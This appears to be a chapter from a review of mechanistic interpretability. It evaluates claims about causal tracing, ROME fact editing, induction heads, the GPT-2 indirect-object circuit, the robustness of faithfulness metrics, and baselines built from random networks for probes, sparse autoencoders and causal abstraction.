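The edit at layer 12 worked only with directions learned from verbs. Directions learned from subjects had no effect in layers 10 to 12, which fits Lasri's finding that nouns and verbs have separate encodings. A researcher who tried only directions learned from subjects could have wrongly concluded that the top layers don't use a linear encoding of number.

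Hao and Linzen got similar results on all 25 MultiBERTs, which are copies of BERT trained from different random seeds. They also checked for side effects by making the same edit to words other than nouns and verbs. BERT predicted those words as well as before. Editing eight random directions instead multiplied its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by about 53.

The strongest edits used an α of 5, which moves a representation to the other side, four times as far out as it started. In the example, "was" would land at (−12, 1), well beyond "were". Such vectors may never occur in normal use, but smaller values of α gave the same pattern with weaker effects.

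Claim 18, that BERT relies on a linear encoding of number for agreement, held up. Lasri and colleagues based it on experiments that erased number information, and Hao and Linzen then produced the predicted errors with a different intervention, different sentences and many seeds. Hao and Linzen's stronger claim, that linear encodings "fully determine" BERT's choice of verb, is less secure. They tested it on sentences built from one template, and in the earlier behavioural tests on Wikipedia sentences, BERT's choice also depended on the words near the verb.

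## Located facts and circuits

The experiments on grammatical number started with a property that a probe could read. Other researchers started with a behaviour, such as naming the right city, and looked for the components that produce it. Their critics asked what exactly the interventions had measured and whether slightly different ones would have given a different result. They rarely had to ask whether a correlation was causal, because this work relied on interventions from the beginning.

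Jesse Vig and others brought the basic method, causal mediation analysis, to language models in 2020 to study gender bias. GPT-2 tends to continue "The nurse said that" with "she". They replaced "nurse" with "man", recorded the value of one attention head or neuron, and copied that value into the run on the original sentence. If "he" then became more likely, some of the word's influence on the pronoun passed through that component. Most of the effect passed through a small part of the network.

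### Three runs to trace a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used the same idea to find where GPT-2 XL, a version with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown ___":

1. In the clean run, the model reads the normal prompt and predicts "Seattle". A program saves the representation of every token at every layer.
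2. In the corrupted run, the program adds random noise to the starting vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle". The model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, the program adds the noise again but puts back the clean representation of one token at one layer. The later layers then compute as usual.

Two differences in the probability of the right answer summarise the result:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

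indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

If the probabilities were 0.90, 0.05 and 0.45, restoring that one representation would recover 0.40 of the 0.85 that the noise removed.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring some representations of the prompt's last token recovered much of this, which is unsurprising because the model makes its prediction there. The new finding was a second site in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject, where restoring the representation at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. When Meng and colleagues restored only what the feed-forward layers had added at this site, they recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

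They then restored representations while holding the feed-forward layers at their corrupted values. Restoring a low layer now had almost no effect, while restoring a higher one worked nearly as well as before. Information about the subject therefore seems to have to pass through the middle feed-forward layers before it can contribute to the answer. The same pattern did not appear when they held the attention layers fixed instead.

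From this they proposed that the middle feed-forward layers retrieve facts about a subject while processing its last token, and that attention in higher layers carries those facts to the end of the prompt. They also guessed that any of the middle layers could store any fact.

### Rewriting one fact

To test the proposal, Meng and colleagues tried to change a fact by editing a single layer. They treated the second matrix of its feed-forward network, W, as a memory that returns a value vector when it receives a key vector. The key k for the Space Needle is the vector that W receives at the subject's last token, averaged over 50 short random texts that end with the name. An optimiser then searches for a value v that makes the model put the Space Needle in Paris without changing how it completes "Space Needle is a". The edited matrix is

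W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ ÷ (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. C summarises the keys from Wikipedia text, and including it minimises the change to other memories. The method is called ROME, for rank-one model editing.

On a standard test with 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. But ordinary training of a single layer on the new fact reached 99.6%, so changing an answer is weak evidence of where the model stored the old one. Meng and colleagues gave more weight to how well the edits generalised. On a harder set of false statements, their edits carried over to rephrased prompts and mostly left similar subjects alone, while the methods they compared it with did only one or the other. Niu and colleagues later found that the edits often failed to carry over to a reversed sentence.

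### Does tracing show where to edit?

If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, an edit to that fact should work best in the layers where its tracing effect is largest. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. They measured an edit's success as a share of the greatest possible improvement:

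rewrite score = [P(new answer after) − P(new answer before)] ÷ [1 − P(new answer before)]

The correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, and close to zero at most other layers. Layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effects raised this to 94.8%. Edits also worked for many facts that tracing placed in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that the editing methods used.

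A low correlation is partly inevitable when nearly every edit succeeds. The average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to predict. The 94.7% probably reflects little more than the failure of edits to the last layer. Hase and colleagues therefore also tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, with several editing methods. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. It helped most when the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise added to the subject, which is almost the same task as the tracing experiment. They got similar results with GPT-2 XL and a second set of facts.

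Hase and colleagues concluded that tracing and editing measure different things. Tracing shows where information about the answer passes through the running model, while editing shows where a change to the weights can redirect the answer. Each layer adds to a running total, so a large enough addition at one layer may override what the others contribute. Many layers would also accept an edit if any middle layer could store any fact, but edits worked well outside the middle too.

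This criticism does not refute the tracing results themselves. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped reveal the role of early and middle feed-forward layers at the subject's last token, and that ROME does better on average at that token than at others. But they note that tracing usually restores several neighbouring layers at once, sometimes ten, so it gives only an approximate location.

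Claim 19, that GPT models store facts in the middle feed-forward layers at the subject's last token, survives in a narrower form. On average, those layers matter for recalling a fact when the model processes that token. For many individual facts, however, causal tracing points elsewhere. The success of edits does not confirm the location either, though it first seemed to.

### Induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied attention heads that look back at what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. When the text contains [A][B] ... [A], these heads make [B] more likely to come next. For example, the opening of *Harry Potter* mentions "Mr and Mrs Dursley", so when "Mrs" appears again a few sentences later, a model with such heads can predict "Dursley".

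The simplest version needs two heads in different layers. The first copies information about each token to the next one, so the representation of "Dursley" also records that "Mrs" came before it. The second, the induction head, uses this record when it updates the second "Mrs". It attends to "Dursley", because that token came after "Mrs" earlier, and raises the word's score. (The model splits "Dursley" into shorter tokens, and the same steps apply to each.) The procedure works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training.

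Induction heads also cause a characteristic mistake, predicting a repeat where the text introduces something new. Olsson and colleagues compared models from just before and after induction heads form in training. The later models were better at completing "The Dursleys" once the name had appeared, but worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because they predicted "Dursley" again.

To identify these heads, the team fed models a random sequence of tokens and then repeated it, so the models couldn't rely on familiar phrases. A head counted as an induction head if, during the repeat, it attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time and raised that token's score. Among the 34 models the team examined, induction heads formed in every model with more than one layer. They never formed in one-layer models, as the two-step account predicts. The team then altered the design so that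 a token's key could include information from the previous token, which makes the first head unnecessary. With this change, one-layer models became much better at using earlier text.

More recent work supports the causal part of the claim. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the effect of removing every induction head from three models as they predicted artificial token sequences. Performance fell to chance in the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. It also fell a lot in the 3-billion-parameter model but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of randomly chosen other heads did little or no harm in any of the models.

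*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) gives a partial theory of how induction heads arise, using a modified two-layer transformer and a minimal task. It proves that the model's weights stay within 19 dimensions during training, and shows in experiments that three of these account for the appearance of the induction head. The time before the head appears grows with the square of the length of the text.

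Claim 20, that induction heads exist and copy, held up. It was easier to support because induction heads are defined by their behaviour, so any head that passes the repetition test counts, whatever else it does. The removal experiments also showed that some models depend on these heads to continue a pattern.

### Do they account for most in-context learning?

Olsson and colleagues also proposed something much bolder, that induction heads might be the mechanism for most in-context learning in large models. In-context learning is a model's ability to improve its predictions using earlier parts of the same text, with no change to its weights. They measured it by comparing the model's loss at two places:

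in-context learning = average loss at the 50th token − average loss at the 500th token

In models with more than one layer, this figure rose abruptly early in training, from under 0.15 to about 0.4, and then stayed there. At 0.4, the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th. Induction heads formed during the same period.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" gave strong evidence for small models without feed-forward layers, where removing the induction heads removed almost all of the in-context learning. For the largest models, the paper reported no removal experiments. Its evidence was that induction heads formed at the same time as in-context learning improved, along with some striking examples, such as a head in a 13-billion-parameter model that passed the repetition test and also attended to the matching word in another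 language during translation. The paper called this evidence "preliminary and indirect" and warned that other mechanisms that combine several layers might form at the same moment.

Many people instead use "in-context learning" to mean performing a task after seeing a few examples of it. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", a model should answer "small". Literal copying doesn't help here, because "big" has not appeared before. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output indicates which task the examples illustrate. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt so that the examples no longer revealed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts for that task, and measured how much more probable the right answer became.

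One study compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters, including GPT-2 and Llama 2. The two groups hardly overlapped. In seven models, the top 2% of heads by induction score included none of the top 2% by function-vector score. But a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90% to 95% of all heads in its model, so removing induction heads could also damage the function-vector mechanism.

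When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads regardless of whether they were also function-vector heads, accuracy on tasks with ten examples fell more than when they removed random heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads but keeping the top function-vector heads did about as little harm as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads but keeping the top induction heads still did serious harm, especially in the larger models.

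The result changed with the older measure, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with over 345 million parameters, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads, though the gap shrank as models grew. In the smallest models, removing either type did little more damage than removing random heads. So part of the disagreement came from using the same name for two abilities.

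Induction heads may still matter for how models learn to use examples in a prompt. In the Pythia family, whose developers published copies saved throughout training, induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and accuracy on tasks with examples began to rise at around the same time. Function-vector heads appeared at about step 16,000. Many of them began as induction heads, and Yin and Steinhardt never saw a change in the other direction. They suggest that induction heads help models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism, but they did not test this by preventing induction heads from forming.

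The evidence supports claim 21, that induction heads account for most in-context learning, only in small models without feed-forward layers. In larger models, induction heads contribute to the ability that Olsson and colleagues measured, but nobody has shown that they account for most of it. The popular version of the claim, that induction heads explain how large models learn tasks from examples, failed in the models that Yin and Steinhardt tested.

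### A circuit for choosing a name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain one behaviour of GPT-2 small from beginning to end. The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. In 99.3% of such sentences, generated from 15 templates, the model gave the indirect object a higher probability than the subject.

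The main measure was the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. A logit is the score a model computes for a possible next token before it turns all the scores into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

The team worked backwards from the output. For each head, they replaced its direct contribution to the logits with its contribution on a sentence with three unrelated names, and noted how far the logit difference fell. Once they had found the heads that mattered most, they looked for earlier heads that affected those heads, and so on. They ended up with 26 heads in seven groups:

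| Group | What the heads do in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first one and mark the name as repeated |
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the next token |
| Induction heads | At the second "John", attend to the token after the first one, which also marks the name as repeated |
| S-inhibition heads | At the end of the prompt, reduce the name mover heads' attention to "John" |
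| Name mover heads | At the end of the prompt, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Raise the logit of "Mary" if the name mover heads are missing |

Together, the circuit's heads find the names, discard the repeated one, and output the one that is left. Here the induction heads point to the earlier "John" instead of copying a name to the output, so a model can use such heads for more than copying.

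To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside it, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences from the same template with three unrelated names. They left the feed-forward layers intact. The logit difference fell by 0.46, to 87% of the full model's. This faithfulness score is the same kind of quantity as the sufficiency score in the first section.

A circuit can be faithful and still leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose a model has two separate sets of heads, either of which can do the job. Each set alone would get a perfect score. Wang and colleagues therefore also required completeness: if someone removes a group of heads K from both the circuit C and the full model M, the two should still behave alike. With F as the average logit difference,

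incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small for every choice of K. It was small when they chose K at random or removed one of the seven groups. But when a program searched for the worst K, the gap reached 3.09, nearly as large as the model's whole logit difference. A much smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, did about equally badly in this search. The team reported this themselves and wrote that the circuit "fails to pass the most challenging tests".

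Other evidence supports Wang and colleagues' account of what the heads do. If the model relies on finding the repeated name, it should make more mistakes when both names are repeated. To test this, they put an extra sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", between the one that introduces both people and the one in which John hands something over. GPT-2 ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence was about John. The team acknowledges that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit, but the result could have contradicted their account.

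### What the 87% depends on

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept the circuit fixed and varied the test. They listed six choices that a researcher has to make about an ablation, and found that no two of seven earlier studies had made all of them in the same way. For the name circuit, reasonable changes moved the score in both directions:

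| Change to the original test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections between components instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Use values from one other sentence instead of an average | Lower |
| Ablate the circuit's heads at none of their token positions, only other heads | Lower |
| Compute the average from more sentences | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each sentence and then average the percentages | Much higher |

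The original test kept each of the circuit's heads working only at the token positions where the circuit uses it, and the third change drops that restriction. The last change affects the result when sentences differ. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 89%, while averaging the separate percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%.

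Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections, so ablating connections is arguably the fairest test of it. When each connection was tested at its own token positions, the median score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did. Scores also varied widely between sentences under a single method, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

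Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Replacing a head's output with an average removes what differs between sentences, such as the names, and keeps what they share, such as the fact that a name comes next. Replacing it with zeros removes both. They tested tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuit was known. One connection carried only token positions, which are the same for every input, so it belonged to the circuit under zero ablation but not when the replacement values came from another input. Three automatic search methods had appeared to miss part of the true circuit, but all three recovered it perfectly once the researchers used the same kind of ablation to define and search for the circuit.

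### Components that compensate

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads when they ablated all the name mover heads at once. They expected the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because eight other heads had begun to do the same work. The team suspected that this redundancy came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages it to develop backups.

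McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that later layers also compensate for ablated ones in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. The model was a 7-billion-parameter member of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. On 1,209 factual prompts, they ablated one layer at a time and measured how much each later layer contributed directly to the logit of the model's preferred answer. After they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, and some late feed-forward layers that normally lower the preferred answer's logit lowered it less. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where these two changes together offset about 70% of the reduction in the logit.

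An ablation can therefore make an important component look unimportant. If a layer adds 2.0 to the right answer's logit and later layers make up 1.4 of that when the layer is removed, the ablation shows a loss of only 0.6. The necessity score in the first section measures only this smaller figure, not the 2.0 that the layer contributes in the intact model. Compensation may be one reason why Michel and colleagues could remove most heads from BERT one at a time without much harm, though none of these studies tested that.

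McGrath and colleagues could not explain why models learn to compensate for damage that never occurs in normal use. They ablated whole layers, so their experiment also does not show whether the same few heads compensate each time.

### The subspace illusion

Some researchers patch only one direction of a representation, hoping to change a single piece of information. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed that such a patch can have exactly the expected effect for the wrong reason. A network with three internal numbers is enough to see how. For an input x, the numbers are (x, 0, x), and

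output = 2 × second number + third number

The output always equals x and comes entirely from the third number. The first number also tracks the input but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output if it were not always zero.

With x = 1, the network gives (1, 0, 1). Patching in the value from a run with x = 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0) adds 2 to each of the first two numbers, giving (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The patch produced this result by using the idle first number to switch on a pathway that the network never uses. Someone who saw only the output would wrongly conclude that the direction carries the network's information about x. Patching the third number alone also gives 5, so the output can't be used to tell which direction the network really uses.

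Makelov and his co-authors reported such directions in GPT-2 models, for both the name task and factual recall. They argued that rank-one edits can work in a similar way, which would help explain why edits succeed in layers where tracing shows little effect.

Zhengxuan Wu and others replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion would also cover some intuitive and desirable explanations, and that the cases found in real models resulted from how Makelov's team had trained and tested its directions. The arithmetic of the small example is sound, so a successful patch is not enough to show that a model normally uses a direction. How often this misleads anyone in practice is still disputed. The risk is greatest for directions that an optimiser chose for their effect on the output. It is lower for the edits to grammatical number in the previous section, because they relied on probes, and a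 trained probe is likely to give little weight to an activation that never varies. Wang and colleagues mostly patched and ablated whole heads, so the illusion threatens finer claims about what each head carries more than the list of heads.

### Would the search find the same circuit again?

Finding the name circuit took a lot of manual work, and researchers have since written programs that search for circuits automatically. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) examined how stable their results are. They used the name task and two others, with GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. For each, they drew 100 random samples from the same set of prompts, allowing repeats, and ran the whole search on every sample.

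Circuit overlap was measured as the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.561. At that level, two circuits with 100 connections each would share about 72. Overlap was 0.790 for new prompts from the same generator and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. Circuits were less stable in the Llama models than in GPT-2.

Part of the instability comes from the models. Méloux and colleagues also calculated each connection's effect in GPT-2 small exactly, and it still varied between prompts, with a standard deviation of about half the average. The fast approximations that search programs use increased this variation, often raising the standard deviation above the average. The programs must then keep or discard each connection, so a small change in a borderline score can change the circuit.

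The circuits found also depended on the method's settings. On the name task in one Llama model, some settings gave circuits whose overlap with a typical one was only 0.071. This is less serious than it sounds, because those circuits had only 3 to 12 connections, so a few differences were enough to make the overlap very low. They also disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. No setting produced a good circuit in this case, so the low overlap does not show that the search found several different good circuits.

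Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average overlap across such samples exceeds 0.8. They tested one family of search programs and gave every connection equal weight, so circuits whose connections keep changing could still have a stable core. They did not rerun the manual search that found the name circuit.

Claim 22, that the indirect-object circuit is faithful and complete, holds only in a narrower form. The circuit reproduces most of GPT-2 small's average preference for the right name under the ablation used in the original paper. The paper's account of how the model handles the repeated name also correctly predicted a new kind of error. Judged separately, the completeness claim would fail on the paper's own evidence.

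## The same methods on networks with random weights

To judge a positive result, it helps to know how often the method reports a finding where there is none. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond. A typical scan is divided into about 130,000 small cells, so testing each one separately is almost certain to produce a false positive. Science News' *Trawling the brain* reported that the active regions disappeared after a statistical check for false positives.

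For language models, a network with random weights can take the salmon's place.

### Sentiment in an untrained BERT

Méloux and others (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT with random weights and averaged each sentence's token representations. At every layer, they took the directions along which these averages varied most and tested whether each correlated with the review's sentiment. Some correlations were significant at the usual threshold of p < 0.05. A probe trained on the same representations also predicted sentiment better than chance.

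Chance explains the correlations. Even when there is no real relationship, about one test in twenty passes a threshold of 0.05, so 200 tests would produce about ten false positives. The standard correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which here would give 0.00025. Méloux's team deliberately left this correction out to imitate the salmon analysis, and did not expect the correlations to remain significant with it.

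The probe's success is not due to chance, so the correction does not remove it. Even a BERT with random weights gives "terrible" and "wonderful" different vectors, and some of the difference remains after averaging. The probe then learns from the labels which differences go with bad reviews, so its success does not show that BERT had learned about sentiment.

The paper separates four ways in which an interpretability result can go wrong:

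| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result changes with the seed, data or settings, or nobody corrected for the number of tests. | Circuit searches on resampled prompts find different connections. |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. | BERT's best single attention head finds only a third of grammatical links. |
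| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well. | Either of two sets of heads can do the same job. |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The researcher measures one thing and claims another. | A probe can read a property, and a paper concludes that the model uses it. |

The random BERT results combine estimation error with a mismatch between what was measured and what was claimed. Ordinary statistics can deal with the first problem, and comparisons with random networks help with the second. Méloux's team considers non-identifiability the deepest problem, and illustrates it with a tiny network in which two components, A and B, each copy an input that is 0 or 1. The output is 1 if either component is 1. If a researcher sets one component to 0, the other still gives the right output every time, so ablation supports three possible circuits: A alone, B alone,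 or both together. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 helps to separate them, because the full network then outputs 1 while the circuit containing only B predicts 0. In a large model, nobody knows in advance which interventions would separate the possible circuits.

### Random sentence encoders

Researchers had noticed the problem before BERT existed. *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (2018) introduced the ten tasks that Jawahar and colleagues later used on BERT. In it, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues tested recurrent networks that turn a sentence into one vector, including some with random weights. The inputs were pretrained word vectors, so only the part that combines the words was random. The table gives probe accuracy in percent for one design.

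| Task | Guessing | Average of the word vectors | Random network | Trained to translate into French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 |
| Subject number | 50.0 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 |
| Top-level phrases | 5.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 |
| Swapped neighbouring words | 50.0 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 73.7 |
| Replaced word | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 |
| Words contained | 0.5 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 |

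The network trained on translation scored 89.5% on tense, the random network scored 89.2%, and an average of the word vectors scored 89.1%. The trained network's score is therefore little evidence that it learned about tense from translation. In 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb's tense was also the most common tense in the sentence, so a probe could rely on the other verbs. Training made a larger difference to the scores for subject number and top-level phrases, and it made individual words harder to recover.

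The replaced-word result is odd because the random network does as well as the trained one, even though averaging the word vectors barely helps. Conneau and colleagues suspected that something in the architecture was responsible but could not identify it. In Jawahar's later probes, even BERT's best layer scored lower, although those probes used a different kind of sentence vector.

The gap between random and trained networks also depends on how much labelled data the probe gets. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, compared a random recurrent network with language models trained on up to 63 million sentences. They used part of speech and a much finer set of 1,327 tags, called supertags, that describe how each word combines with others. These are accuracies for the first recurrent layer, with the largest training set:

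| Task | Labelled data used | Each word's most frequent tag (%) | Random network (%) | Language model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | All | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.7 |
| Part of speech | 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| Supertags | All | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.0 |
| Supertags | 1% | 62.3 | 60.9 | 83.9 |

The random network is only three points behind on part of speech with all the data, but with 1% of the data it is 20 points behind and does worse than a rule that ignores context. Zhang and Bowman suspected that, given enough examples, the probe could identify the neighbouring words and memorise which tags went with each combination. To check this, they trained probes to identify the neighbouring words, and the probes did better on the random networks than on any trained one. Control tasks expose the same kind of memorising by changing the labels instead of the network.

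### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders learn without labels, so they cannot memorise them, but the usual measures of their quality have a similar weakness. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Thomas Heap and others trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Another language model described each sampled feature based on text that activated it, then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the feature. As a control, Heap's team also ran the trained models with a new random vector for every occurrence of every token.

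The descriptions worked about as well for random networks as for trained ones, especially in the larger models, while the control scored close to chance. A good score therefore seems to require a consistent vector for each word, but not a trained network.

The features themselves did differ. One feature from a randomised 6.9-billion-parameter network responded to the token "lat", whether in "latimes", "superlativeness" or the surname Dovlatov. A feature from the trained network responded to phrases about economic development. Heap's team measured this difference with entropy:

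H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

Here pₜ is token t's share of the feature's total activation on its top examples. The entropy H is 0 for a feature that responds to only one token and 3 for one that responds equally to eight. It rose with depth in the trained networks and was generally lower in the random ones. But the control also had high entropy, so entropy is only useful alongside the description score. Heap's team claims that the average description score fails to show autoencoders learning anything extra from trained models, not that they learn nothing extra.

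In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model but randomised part of the autoencoder. Each feature has a direction, which it adds to the reconstruction, and a set of weights that determine when it activates. They fixed one or the other at random values, or let the directions move only a limited distance from a random start. These restricted autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on feature descriptions (0.87 against 0.90), on detecting known concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and on targeted edits to the model (0.73 against 0.72).

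The "limited distance" still left room to learn, since a direction could turn by up to 37 degrees. Korznikov and colleagues ran a test that is harder to dismiss, using artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although they reproduced 71% of the variation in the data.

Some researchers now run such checks on their own findings. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) describes a change that fine-tuning makes to a model's activations, detected with a trained autoencoder. A random autoencoder detected the change just as clearly (z = −16.4 against −15.9). The paper therefore still reports the change, but not as evidence about the autoencoder's features.

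### Causal abstraction

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) found in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that one kind of intervention can also succeed on networks with random weights, even though interventions test what a network does with its representations.

The method, causal abstraction, compares a network with a simple algorithm that someone has proposed for it. For the task of choosing a name, the algorithm might first work out whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, and then use that to pick the answer. To look for this intermediate value in the network, a researcher does the following:

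1. Choose an alignment map φ, a reversible function that turns a representation into a new list of numbers, and reserve some of those numbers for the intermediate value.
2. Run the network on two sentences and copy the reserved numbers from the second into the first.
3. Convert the result back with φ⁻¹ and let the later layers finish.
4. Check whether the output matches what the algorithm gives after the same swap.

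The share of matches is called the interchange intervention accuracy, and training searches for the φ that maximizes it. Most researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions and without a limit of this kind, a perfect map exists between any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task.

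One condition is that different inputs never produce the same representation, which Pimentel and colleagues also assumed in their proof about probes. Each representation then identifies its input, so φ can work like an enormous lookup table that turns every swap into a vector that produces the required output. When it does, φ performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

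The proof does not show that training can find such maps, but in the experiments it found some very good ones. Flexible maps reached over 80% on a yes-or-no task in a small network with random weights, and 100% on the name task in Pythia models with random weights. They also fitted the algorithm to fully trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which cannot do the task.

Two precautions helped. The first was to use linear maps, whose scores followed a 410-million-parameter model's progress during training much more closely than those of flexible maps. The linear maps came near 100% only when the model was fully trained, though they sometimes scored higher than the model itself. The second was to test the maps on sentences with names absent from their training data. Flexible maps did badly on these, as a lookup table would.

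*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had yet found a non-linear representation of a causal variable in a pretrained large language model, which gives some support for linear maps. This evidence is weak if most people have searched with linear maps. The edits to grammatical number that claim 18 is based on were linear, so Sutter's theorem does not undermine them.

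### A random network still carries information

Unlike a dead salmon, a random network does process its input. The proof by Pimentel and colleagues implies that a probe that reads parts of speech from a random BERT has found information that is really there. Heap's team similarly suggests that autoencoders may accurately describe structure that random layers preserve from the text. Success on a random network therefore doesn't discredit a method, but the evidence of learning is how much better the method does on the trained network.

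Méloux's team turned this into a test. It runs the same analysis on B random networks, counts how many score at least as well as the trained one, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that do as well) ÷ (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p is 1/21, or just under 0.05. The team used 100 in each of three probing experiments.

In the first test, on the sentiment of 1,000 sentences, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the BERTs with random weights. The trained BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, especially since its advantage grew in the later layers. In the second test, on part of speech, only the middle layers were statistically distinguishable from the random BERTs. The other layers also contain part-of-speech information, but much of it is already available from the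 tokens.

The third experiment tested whether a probe could read latitude and longitude from Pythia-160m's representations of place names. The team kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. This fell to about 38% after all the random layers, but rose slightly after the trained ones. The difference between the trained and random networks in the final layers was far too large to be chance, so those trained layers had learned something about geography, but most of the geographic information was already in the word vectors.

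The right comparison depends on the claim. Randomising every weight tests whether training matters, while randomising all but the word vectors tests what the layers add. Some comparisons are too easy to beat. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, found that shuffling the labels was a useless check because every smoothly varying quantity passed it. The study instead compared each score with the top 5% of scores from networks that were untrained or trained on other equations.

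### How far a positive result should move us

Bayes' rule shows how much a baseline matters:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(positive result if the mechanism is present) ÷ P(positive result if it is absent)

As a hypothetical example, suppose a model is as likely as not to contain some mechanism, so the prior odds are 1. One method gives a positive result 90% of the time when the mechanism is present and 60% of the time when it is absent. A positive result raises the odds to 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, a probability of 60%. A second method also gives a positive result 90% of the time when the mechanism is present, but only 5% of the time when it is absent. A positive result from this method raises the odds to 18, a probability of about 95%. A researcher who never tried the two methods on a network without the mechanism could not tell them apart, because they detect it equally often when it is present.

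Random networks help to estimate the second probability. A researcher can also control it by counting a result as positive only if it beats 95% of random networks, which limits false positives on such networks to about 5%. But this stricter threshold will miss some real mechanisms. If the detection rate fell from 90% to 30%, the odds would be 6 to 1 and the probability about 86%.

Repeating the weaker method may add almost nothing, but a positive result from an independent check with a 90% true positive rate and a 5% false positive rate would raise the odds from 1.5:1 to 27:1, a probability of about 96%.

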